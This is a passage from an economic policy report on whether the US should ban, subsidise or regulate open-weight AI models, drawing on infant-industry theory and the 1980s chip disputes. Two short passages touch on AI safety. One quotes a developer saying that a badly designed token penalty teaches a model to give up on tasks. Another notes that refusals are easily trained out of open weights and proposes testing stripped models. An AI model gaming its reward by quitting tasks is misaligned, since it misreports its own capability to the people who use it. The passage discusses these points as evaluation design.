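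**Hosts** have more at risk. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which all signed, make money by running models that other companies publish. In the pricing example, hosts lose 12 of their 54 customers to the closed lab even if they can offer a permitted replacement at $5. Microsoft and Amazon host models too, and Microsoft has a further motive as a software company. Thompson notes that the labs are moving into software, and that access to competitive models would help existing software companies resist them.

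Start-ups would pay the higher prices. Newcomer reports that more than 200 start-ups and investors formed a trade association, the Little Tech Alliance, whose first act was to write to the administration opposing a ban. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, sided with them, calling the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable and warning of companies seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to control.

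OpenAI and Google joined the letter the weekend after its release, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The venture firm Foundation Capital accuses OpenAI of supporting the letter in public while working against it in private. Ball's post is at best indirect evidence for that. He wrote it as a guess about what the government would do, but he also called creating regulatory risk the government's "best strategy", and CEPA reads the post as advocacy.

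Ball's version would be milder than a ban. He did not want to scare the big American cloud companies out of hosting Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Banks and hospitals would avoid the Chinese models, while start-ups would keep the cheap option. A closed lab could profit from this because it negotiates prices with large customers individually. In the example, it could charge the bank $10 and the start-up $8.50.

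**Anthropic** did not sign. In a separate statement in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would shield US labs from competition without stopping hostile governments or criminals. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

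Just Security calls this an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors, and predicts that officials would use unproven distillation claims to ban Chinese models. Amodei's statement does not ask for such a ban, and his argument against bans would apply to it. But he does not say what the "policy interventions" against distillation should be, so officials could cite his concern to support measures he opposes.

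Anthropic would also gain commercially from the measures it does support. Chinese developers with fewer chips and less distilled data would probably fall further behind, which would make the closed labs' extra quality worth more. If buyers in the example valued that extra quality at $0 to $18 instead of $0 to $12, the lab's best price would be $11.50 and its profit would rise by 59%, nearly as much as under the restriction. Every published model would remain legal, and the open model in the example would still cost $2.

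## Are domestic open models an infant industry, and would subsidies work?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee put building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models first among its recommendations. The oldest economic case for this kind of government support is the infant-industry argument. A country may be well suited to an industry but never enter it, because foreign firms that started earlier have more experience and lower costs. If the government shelters domestic firms for a few years while they learn, they may catch up and then compete without help.

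### When is protection worth its cost?

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century economist, thought a tariff to protect an infant industry could be justified only if it was temporary, the industry suited the country, and foreigners led simply because they had started sooner. His test is whether the industry can eventually survive without protection.

Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, added later in the century that the industry must not only survive but also produce gains that repay, with interest, what the country spent protecting it through higher prices or taxes. Suppose a government spends $2 billion a year for five years and discounts future money at 5% a year. That spending is worth about $8.7 billion at the outset. If the industry then benefits the country for ten years, the gains must come to about $1.4 billion a year. But if the industry would have grown up by itself five years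 after the subsidies ended, only the first five years of gains count, and they must reach about $2.6 billion a year.

An industry can pass both tests and still not need government support. A firm that expects early losses and larger later profits can raise money from investors, as many technology companies have. The case for public support depends on a reason investors would hold back, usually a spillover. A firm may spend years learning to make something, then lose its engineers to a rival or see the rival copy its product. Investors who expect this will put in too little, even when the country as a whole would gain.

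### Why economists prefer a subsidy to a tariff

Suppose an imported product sells for $100, and domestic factories can make 50 units at $120 each. Buyers would take 100 units at $100 but only 80 at $120. The government can keep the factories running with a $20 duty on each imported unit or a $20 subsidy for each domestic unit.

| | $20 duty | $20 subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Price buyers pay | $120 | $100 |
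| Domestic units sold | 50 | 50 |
| Imported units sold | 30 | 50 |
| Loss to buyers | $1,800 | None |
| Government budget | Gains $600 | Pays $1,000 |
| Net cost to the country | $1,200 | $1,000 |

The factories make the same 50 units and gain the same experience either way. The duty costs $200 more because some people who would have paid $100 go without. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, prefers a production subsidy for the same reason, since it does not distort what consumers buy. A ban works like a duty high enough to stop all imports, so buyers pay more and the government collects nothing.

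The taxes that fund subsidies discourage some work and investment. Subsidies can also fail to encourage learning. The American trade economist Robert Baldwin pointed out in 1969 that a protected firm can wait to copy whichever competitor takes the risk of learning. Paying directly for the research or training that benefits other firms avoids much of this problem.

With open-weight models the choice is easier still, because a duty cannot reach a free file.

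### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Governments usually protect a whole country at once, and they choose which industries to protect, so it is hard to know what would have happened without protection. Juhász found a case in which a war shielded producers from foreign competition, as a tariff would.

Britain mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century and banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Smugglers continued the trade by longer routes. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France, while the routes to the south changed little.

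Juhász could therefore compare regions under one government by how much their cost of trading with Britain had risen. She took spindle counts from handwritten industrial surveys and traced shipping routes through 20 years of *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection predicted extra spinning capacity about as large as the average region's entire capacity in 1812. Wool yarn and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no similar effect, so other wartime disruption probably does not explain the result.

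Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in regions with more spindles were also more productive 30 years later. France kept duties on cotton goods after the war, so these comparisons cannot show that its mills could have survived open competition. But French cotton exports also rose, both in absolute terms and relative to Britain's. In the version published in 2018, Juhász reports that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

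This is good evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry. Juhász does not claim that the benefits made up for the years in which French buyers paid more for yarn, and she warns against treating her results as a case for protection elsewhere. French spinners could get blueprints of the machines but lacked practical experience of running them, and British law stopped people with that experience from emigrating. Technology and staff move between countries much more easily now. In an interview with Smith (2018), in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, she said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

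### American tinplate

Tinplate is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, and until 1890 American canners bought nearly all of theirs from Wales. This was partly because the Treasury secretary decided in 1864 that a clerk had misplaced a comma in the tariff law, which cut the duty on tinplate from more than 50% to 15%. Three American firms entered the business in the early 1870s, when prices were high, and all three had closed by 1877. They accused Welsh producers of dumping, but the Welsh mills had simply built too much capacity.

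The McKinley tariff of 1890 raised the duty on tinplate from about 30% to over 70%. Opponents feared that it would burden canners without creating a domestic industry, so the law would end the duty after six years unless American output reached a third of imports, which it easily did. American mills supplied nearly 90% of the market by 1899. The industry passed Mill's test, since by about 1910 its tinplate was cheaper than Britain's and the United States was a net exporter.

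Irwin (2000), in *Did Late-Nineteenth-Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?*, estimated what would have happened without the new duty. He modelled when American firms found production worthwhile, based on the duty, American and British iron prices, Welsh profit margins and market size, then reran the model with the old rate. He estimated that American production would have begun about a decade later anyway, as American iron prices fell towards the British level. The benefit of having the industry ten years earlier was smaller than the cost, so the tariff failed Bastable's test.

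The cost estimates help explain why. Doubling the industry's accumulated output cut its costs by only about 2%, roughly the effect of a 3% fall in the price of iron bars. American mills also seem to have learned more from Welsh production than from their own, though the size of this effect varies between Irwin's models. They hired Welsh workers and bought Welsh machinery. The main obstacle to an American tinplate industry had been the high price of iron, which American duties had helped to raise. If the United States had let in iron bars at the British price, it would have had a tinplate industry for most of the late nineteenth century.

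Broader studies of tariffs give mixed results. Research published by the Cato Institute found no evidence that higher duties raised labour productivity in American manufacturing, and some sign that they lowered it. Harris, Keay and Lewis (2015) found that Canadian tariffs aimed at certain infant industries after 1879 promoted productivity growth.

### South Korea's heavy industry

South Korea's military government promoted industries such as steel, shipbuilding and petrochemicals from 1973 to 1979, mainly through cheap loans from banks it controlled. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with other manufacturers before and during the programme, and after the government cut it back when President Park Chung-hee was assassinated. The government had chosen the industries partly for military reasons, because American troops were leaving, so it is less likely to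 have simply picked industries that were about to grow anyway.

The targeted industries expanded faster and became more competitive abroad. Firms that bought their products gained too, and Lane found that the benefits outlasted the policy, with some appearing only after it had ended. His comparison cannot show whether the policy made South Korea as a whole better off, because the targeted industries may have grown by using loans and engineers that other firms would have used well.

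### What made success more likely

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a 2024 review by Juhász, Lane and the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, finds that recent research is more favourable to industrial policy than older work, much of which could not separate cause from coincidence. The review emphasises that results depend on the setting and on how well a government designs and runs the policy. Juhász told Smith that industrial policies coincided with rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America.

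Support did most good where firms lacked a skill that they could learn only by producing and could not easily hire from abroad. This was true of French spinners but hardly of American tinplate makers. The country also needed the industry's other inputs at a reasonable price, and the government had to be able to stop paying. East Asian governments often judged firms by their exports, a standard that a company cannot meet by lobbying at home. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that support for Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007 raised productivity more when it went to competitive industries or was spread among rival firms.

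### Closed labs are not infants

The large American closed labs already lead the world, so they have no one to catch up with. They have not lacked investors either, since OpenAI and Anthropic received most of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026.

Labs learn by doing, since customers' requests help show where a model fails, but they keep most of those lessons to themselves. Some knowledge escapes through departing staff, published research and distillation. Unauthorised distillation benefits rivals without compensating the lab, but keeping the finished foreign model out of the United States would not stop it.

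### What American open-weight developers have published

Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024 by former DeepMind researchers, released its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Huxiu's *美国版 DeepSeek 交卷了* (2026), a Chinese business report, says Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and stresses that Reflection did not distil other companies' models.

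Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips and ran more than 100 million attempts. According to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Reflection also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens, so that it would finish tasks more cheaply. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that a careless penalty teaches a model to give up, because failing takes fewer tokens than solving the task.

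*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored similarly to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests. GLM-5.2 was only a few months old, so Reflection came close to a leading Chinese developer with its first model. Huxiu notes that Beam is weaker than Kimi K3. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

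Meta had released Muse Spark Open the day before, with 816 billion parameters, calling it the most capable American open-weight model so far. By the companies' own figures, neither model matches the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. But Marshall found four hosts charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's model, against $3 and $15 for K3. At nine input tokens per output token, K3 costs about 2.7 times as much per token, though Meta has not said how many tokens its model needs for a typical task.

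Other American companies occasionally publish weights. OpenAI's August 2025 release was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026, but later models may be closed, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models and has a commercial reason to do so, since whoever runs them needs chips. It also invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to Particle News.

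The government funds some models too. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute models and data to its Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will publish open-weight models for science. The American developer Arcee will train the first model, Genesis-Science-1, and has secured the computing power for it, according to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and code along with its weights.

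These are small sums for this industry. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month renting SpaceX computers. Dataconomy's *DOE announces $320M for Genesis Mission AI initiative* reports that the Energy Department committed a little over $320 million to the whole Genesis Mission, of which open models are one part. The full amount would pay Reflection's rent for about two months.

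### Do the open-weight developers pass the tests?

Open-weight developers meet the spillover condition much better than closed labs do. Under Beam's Apache 2.0 licence, anyone can study the model, retrain it or sell access to it without paying its developer, Reflection. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites reports that some open-weight labs have struggled to raise capital because they give their main product away.

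Developers can limit the spillover. Reflection plans to keep its training data and methods private, and to sell software, support and private installations to companies and governments. Meta's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement if they sell access to Muse Spark Open. Each restriction improves the developer's chance of earning back its costs and reduces the public benefit that would justify a subsidy. The case for public money is stronger for the Allen Institute's models, which come with their data and code.

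The spillovers also cross borders. A Chinese developer can learn from Beam as easily as an American one can, so American taxpayers would pay for some lessons that help Chinese firms. American engineers can also download Qwen or GLM and study how it behaves, much as tinplate makers learned from Wales. Unlike French spinners, American developers can already get much of what their foreign rivals know, though a ban on Chinese weights would make that harder.

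It is unclear whether American open-weight developers are behind because they lack experience. The United States already has people who know how to train strong models, many of them at closed labs. Reflection hired some of them, raised more than $4 billion by Huxiu's count, and came within a few months of GLM-5.2 on its first attempt. This suggests that newcomers can learn quickly without protection.

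Reflection is more likely to struggle to pay for its next models. At $150 million a month, $4 billion would cover about 27 months of its SpaceX lease and nothing else, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Unless services around the models bring in enough money, Reflection will need outside funding for each new model, however much it has learned. An industry in that position fails Mill's test. It would look more like basic research, which governments fund indefinitely because no firm can collect payment from everyone who benefits.

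Network effects are another possible argument for subsidies, because the more people build on a model family, the more tools and derivative models others can use. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that private firms in such markets produce too little, and that even rival subsidies can leave both the importing and the exporting country better off. But American developers already benefit from the Qwen network, so the result supports producing more open models, not necessarily American ones.

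### What Congress and the think tanks propose

The main open-source bill in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, offers developers no direct subsidy. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. The bill directs the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies to increase adoption, and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, according to the summary in his office's *Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

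The assessments would cover censorship, data risks, safeguards against misuse and weapons-related capabilities. As the office describes it, the comparison with American open models would cover adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. It should also compare safeguards, which CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not do.

In November two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Hedlin proposes paying for them through an advance market commitment. The government would announce performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open-weight model met them. Developers could borrow against the promise, and the government would pay nothing if they failed. Donors used such a commitment to expand the supply of pneumococcal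 vaccines for poor countries.

Unlike a vaccine, which stays useful for many years, a model that meets this year's criteria may be out of date next year. The government would have to raise the standard regularly, and it could easily pay for models that companies would have released anyway. Meta released Muse Spark Open without any such commitment. Hedlin thinks the commitment needs to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Twenty billion dollars would cover Reflection's current SpaceX rent for about 11 years, so wasting even a modest share would be expensive.

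Hedlin also suggests that federal agencies should prefer secure American open models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, and that closed labs should sell American open-weight developers the right to distil the labs' models. Selling those rights could transfer knowledge at little public expense, but a closed lab would probably charge enough to make up for helping a cheap competitor.

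*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a bargain that needs no public money. The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return, labs that used the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Hsu's *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* also calls for dependable releases, so that companies building on an American model can count on a successor.

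Whether labs would accept depends on how good the released models had to be. In the earlier pricing example, a better open model that halved the value of a closed lab's extra quality cut the lab's profit by 59%, so a lab would want a great deal of legal protection in exchange for releasing one. It would lose very little by releasing a model no better than the Chinese ones already available, and that release would still help buyers who need an American supplier.

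### What would a subsidy buy?

American companies that are allowed to use Chinese models would get little immediate benefit from an American substitute of similar quality, because they already have a cheap model. The substitute would mostly benefit those that cannot or will not use Chinese models, such as defence contractors and utilities. If the supply of Chinese models stopped, everyone would benefit from having the substitute.

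Defence contractors and utilities can pay for domestic open models. Reflection is aiming at this market and already has agreements with the Energy and War Departments. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as the AI model provider for the national laboratories. A laboratory may want to keep one version of a model for years or use it without an outside connection, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*. Buying models to meet such needs is ordinary procurement, and the government can judge its value like that of any other purchase.

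The risk of a cut-off is a better reason for a subsidy, because no single company would pay to protect all the others. Hsu writes that Chinese authorities have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to their models, including unreleased ones. If access were cut off, the loss would grow only gradually, as the models Americans already had fell behind. The government therefore needs American developers who could catch up within perhaps a year, which is cheaper than paying them to lead at all times. Several competing teams would give better protection than one favoured company whose computer lease might end in 90 days.

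The most useful subsidy might be computing power. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, but open-weight developers have to bid for it against much richer closed labs. If that cost is their main obstacle, as the cost of iron was for tinplate makers, public computing grants would help them without raising the price of anyone's models. The government could award the grants by competition and require recipients to publish their methods as well as their weights. It also supported shared research when it helped fund SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, from 1987.

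### Tying the money to safety tests

Public money lets the government set safety conditions without passing a law that binds every developer. The Energy Department already asks contributors to its open models programme to disclose where a model came from and to provide the training data and evaluation procedures they develop through the programme. Hedlin would make safety a criterion for payment, and the Manhattan Institute would require independent evaluation before each release.

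Evaluators should test the model as an attacker could modify it, because refusals are easy to strip from open weights. Testing only the released version could reward developers for safeguards that can be removed in a weekend. Evaluators would train the refusals away, connect the model to hacking tools, allow it many attempts, and compare its results with those of the best models whose weights are already public. If the new model added little to what attackers could already do, the developer could publish it and collect the payment. If it added a lot, the developer could first give software makers time to fix flaws, as Zhipu did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, or keep the weights private and forgo the payment.

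Subsidies could also pay for safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The filtered models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material and kept their general abilities. But the models were small and could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

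Performance and safety criteria would therefore conflict in coding, Beam's main purpose. A government that paid only for models with weak hacking skills might get models that few programmers wanted. Companies that don't need the money, presumably including Meta, could ignore the conditions.

### The objection that it adds more capable open weights

A subsidy works by producing strong models that anyone can download, including criminals. The harm depends on how the new model compares with those already public. An attacker who has K3 gains little from a weaker American model, so Beam probably adds little danger today. But a subsidy that achieved American leadership by putting American open models ahead of Chinese ones would give every attacker a more capable model, and the objection would grow stronger as that lead grew.

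A cheaper model can also help attackers, even if it is no more capable. Attackers who scan thousands of poorly defended systems want each attempt to be cheap, and Reflection designed Beam to complete tasks with fewer tokens. Developers cannot easily give businesses that saving without also giving it to criminals.

Hedlin replies that a retreat would make matters worse, because other countries would keep adopting Chinese models and the United States would lose the chance to spread better safeguards. This is a good argument about ordinary users. A hospital that switched from a poorly protected Chinese model to a well-tested American one, for example, would be safer from hijacking and hidden flaws. But criminals would keep using whichever model had the weakest safeguards, so spreading safer models would do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

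Hedlin also argues that the two governments could more easily agree to limit open models if both countries had their own. Otherwise Beijing could dismiss an American proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Subsidies might help in this way, but a subsidised industry would also have reason to oppose limits. Reflection and Arcee, which both work with the Energy Department, signed the July industry letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

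Congress could reduce the added risk by paying only for models no more capable than those already public, and by requiring a delay before anything stronger is released. American companies would still have a domestic supplier if Beijing stopped open releases. The rule would be awkward to defend as a way to win the AI race, because the government would be paying American developers to stay level with Chinese ones.

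## What did past chip trade disputes achieve?

The United States has tried many of these tools on computer chips. From 1985 to the early 1990s it used dumping cases, price floors, retaliatory tariffs and a research subsidy to help American chip makers against Japanese rivals, and put duties on Japanese computer screens. Since 2022 it has restricted the chips that China can buy. Like AI models, each new generation of chips costs a lot to develop and much less to produce per extra unit. But anyone can copy a file of model weights, whereas chips have to be made in a factory and shipped across borders.

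### The dumping cases

The dispute with Japan centred on DRAMs, the standard memory chips that hold a computer's data while it works. DRAMs from different firms are nearly interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. Japanese firms had become the largest producers by 1982. In 1985 computer sales slowed, and the DRAM market shrank by about 60%. The price of a 256K chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985 (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). Intel, Motorola and other American companies stopped making DRAMs, leaving Texas Instruments and Micron as the only American firms still making them for sale to others.

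Micron, a small Idaho company, filed an anti-dumping complaint in June 1985 against four Japanese makers of 64K DRAMs. Intel and two others followed with a complaint about EPROMs, another type of memory chip. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on newer DRAMs on its own initiative. It found average dumping margins of about 21% on the 64K chips and, provisionally, about 40% on the newer ones.

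The cases were weaker than these margins suggest. The department compared Japanese prices in the United States with its own estimate of full cost plus profit. The one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable profit figures for 64K chips had earned more than the 8% profit the law assumed. Japan's share of American DRAM purchases had also fallen, from 29.3% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985, and Japanese firms were losing money and laying off staff too. Irwin worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers during part of the dispute, and its economists doubted the industry's case, but these figures came from the trade agencies.

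### Why chip makers sell below cost

A new chip is expensive to make at first because most of each batch does not work. Engineers improve the process by trial and error, so the cost per working chip falls as the firm makes more of them. A firm that expects this may set a low price from the start, which economists call forward pricing.

Suppose a firm's cost falls by 20% each time it doubles its total output, and it charges $7 throughout. These figures are invented. The last column applies the rule of cost plus 8%.

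| Chips made | Cost of each | Profit at $7 | Lowest price under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | $10.00 | −$3.0 million | $10.80 |
| Second million | $8.00 | −$1.0 million | $8.64 |
| Third and fourth million | $6.40 | $1.2 million | $6.91 |
| Fifth to eighth million | $5.12 | $7.5 million | $5.53 |

The firm makes $4.7 million over the life of the chip without driving anyone out of business or raising its price later. A customs officer who looked only at the first two million chips would find dumping. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, argues that tests based on full average cost flag this sort of ordinary competition as dumping, especially in industries with heavy research spending. He accepts that a price below the cost of making one more unit can be a warning sign of predatory behaviour, but learning by doing makes even that test unreliable.

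A full-cost test would likewise condemn almost any new open-weight model, including an American one sold abroad.

### The 1986 agreement

Japan settled just before midnight on 30 July 1986, as the Commerce Department's final findings on EPROMs and the newer DRAMs were due. Its exporters agreed to report their costs, which the department would use to set a minimum price for each company every quarter. Tokyo also agreed to monitor prices in other countries, so that its firms would not dump chips there instead.

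In a secret side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would supply slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. The US government treated this as a commitment, but Japan denied having made one, and the US could not publish the letter to support its claim.

The first price floors used old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheaper in Asia, so traders reportedly bought them there, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip made one trip worth $50,000.

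The only practical way for Japan's trade ministry, MITI, to raise prices was to get Japanese companies to make fewer chips. MITI pressed them to cut output by 10% in February 1987. The American industry association, which had demanded higher prices, complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages.

Washington judged that Japan was still not complying, so on 17 April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. By November he had removed the tariffs imposed for dumping. The rest, imposed for slow progress towards the 20% target, lasted until the two governments renegotiated the deal in 1991.

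### Who gained and who paid

By 1988 demand for computers had recovered, but Japanese chip output had not kept up. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, although it would normally have fallen. Long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed.

Prices would have risen somewhat anyway as demand recovered. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, separated this effect from that of the agreement by comparing Japanese producers with firms elsewhere before and after the retaliation. For 64K and 256K chips, they found that the agreement had about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese firms' costs.

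Japanese producers profited from the higher prices because they still sold most of the world's DRAMs. Market analysts estimated their 1988 profits on the newer 1M chip at $1.2 billion. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) estimates that Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of the producers that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their American competitors.

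Irwin cites rough calculations by the trade economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign chip makers gained $835 million and American chip makers gained $260 million and added about 2,300 jobs. That is roughly $520,000 in higher prices per job added. By another rough estimate, computer makers lost about one job for each job saved in DRAM production.

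Two American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, did very well. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the American firms that had left the DRAM market did not return, even at these prices. Seven companies backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed within months because other large buyers would not commit to its chips.

Flamm argues in his later book, *Mismanaged Trade*, that the agreement taught Japanese firms to act as a cartel, first under MITI's guidance and then privately. A review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Flawed Policy*, finds his price data convincing on this point. Irwin similarly reports that American DRAM prices stayed well above the official floors even after MITI became less involved in 1989.

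EPROMs had price floors too, but their price did not jump in 1988. American firms had never stopped making them, and the Japanese share of the market was much smaller, so Japanese producers could not push up the price by holding back supply.

By that standard, published weights protect buyers well. If Washington negotiated a minimum price for Moonshot's API, customers could switch to an American host running the same model, and Moonshot could not restrict supply because thousands of people already have the weights. Buyers would lose this protection if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. A minimum price on a closed Chinese model with few close rivals could transfer money from American customers to its developer, as minimum prices did with DRAMs.

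### How the price floors ended

Computer makers lost heavily but were slow to organise. They had assumed that the high dumping margins were a bargaining tactic. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, which worked first on the chip agreement. US trade negotiators told the chip makers and computer makers to reach a settlement between themselves, and the 1991 agreement dropped the price floors.

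Users of open-weight models have organised much faster. Start-ups and large technology companies wrote to the administration before it imposed any restriction.

The new agreement kept the 20% target, this time in the published text. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.6% in late 1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992, helped by MITI's pressure on buyers and a weak Japanese economy. Flamm found that American firms had gained in every type of chip, not only in those where they already led, so the agreement probably helped open the market. A target like this would be of little use for AI models because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves block customers in China.

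### South Korea's opening

The agreement covered only Japanese companies. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea could sell at the new high prices without cutting output, and Irwin concludes that this sped up their entry. The encyclopedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement* reports that Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 75% in 1987 to 20% in 2001, while South Korea's rose from 5% to 40%.

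The article oversimplifies when it attributes this shift to the anti-dumping measures. The price floors ended in 1991, and South Korea did not overtake Japan until 1998. Korean firms also faced American dumping cases, including one that Micron filed in 1992. The Commerce Department's provisional margin for Samsung in that case was 87.4%, but the final figure was 0.74% after Samsung supplied its costs. The high prices of 1988 probably helped the Korean firms get started, but they had to compete on cost for years afterwards.

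An American rule against Chinese models would similarly create an opportunity for developers in other countries. France's Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and could offer them to American buyers. New developers would still need to match the quality of the Chinese models, but they would not have to build factories.

### Did Japan's protection create its chip industry?

American chip makers argued that Japan had kept them out of its home market and used that market as a base for exports. This can work in theory, because a firm with guaranteed customers at home makes more chips, learns faster and can sell more cheaply abroad.

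Baldwin and Krugman's *Market Access and International Competition* (1986) tested the idea by simulating the market for 16K DRAMs, the first chip that Japan exported in large numbers. The model had six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones, whose costs fell as their cumulative output grew. Baldwin and Krugman chose the remaining values so that the model reproduced the prices and market shares of 1978 to 1983. American firms sold much less in Japan than the model predicted. Baldwin and Krugman attributed the whole gap to hidden protection, equivalent to a tariff of about 26%.

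In the model, the Japanese firms did not enter the market without the tariff. Protection therefore created an export industry, but Japan lost more than it gained. This is probably because firms in the model enter until profits are close to zero, which leaves little profit to offset the higher prices that Japanese buyers paid.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Baldwin and Krugman urge caution, and much of the gap they attribute to protection could have other causes. They took their learning rate, a 28% fall in costs with each doubling of output, from a government report. Irwin and Klenow later traced that figure to a simple comparison of American prices and output between 1964 and 1975.

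Irwin and Klenow made better estimates from each firm's quarterly shipments, covering seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Even so, in an industry of ten equal firms, about three-quarters of each firm's useful experience would come from the other nine.

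Learning spread between countries as easily as between firms in the same country, so a country that subsidised its own chip makers would also help foreign ones. Irwin and Klenow therefore found no clear case for favouring domestic producers. In five of the seven cases, experience with one generation of chip gave little help with the next, so a country that captured one generation could not count on keeping the market for long.

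No study has measured these rates for AI models, and there are reasons to expect them to differ from those for chips. A developer can reuse training data and software for its next model, so experience may last longer than it did with DRAMs. Knowledge leaks in a similar pattern in both industries. Baldwin and Krugman noted that chip makers photographed rivals' products to copy their circuits but could not see how the factory had got the process right. Published weights reveal the finished model but little about how its developer prepared the data or trained it. Distillation, which has no close equivalent in chips, recovers some of what the weights or the API do not show.

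### The duties on laptop screens

In 1991 the United States put anti-dumping duties on flat-panel displays from Japan, at the request of a few small American manufacturers. The rate on active-matrix screens, the best type for laptops, was about 63%. American manufacturers could not supply computer makers with enough of these screens.

The duty covered imported screens but not finished laptops containing them, so several computer makers began assembling their laptops abroad and importing them complete. The Commerce Department withdrew the duty in 1993, after the main American producer of these screens asked it to. Assembly work had moved from American plants to foreign ones, and American screen makers had gained little.

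AI models are components too, and software is easier to move than a laptop factory. If the US government barred American companies from running Kimi K3 but didn't ban finished products that use it, a foreign company could build a product on K3 and sell it in the United States. Covering those products would require tracing the models inside imported software, which American companies already struggle to do with their own suppliers.

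### SEMATECH

The United States also subsidized research. Fourteen chip companies formed SEMATECH in 1987 to improve American chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so small firms paid a larger share of their sales.

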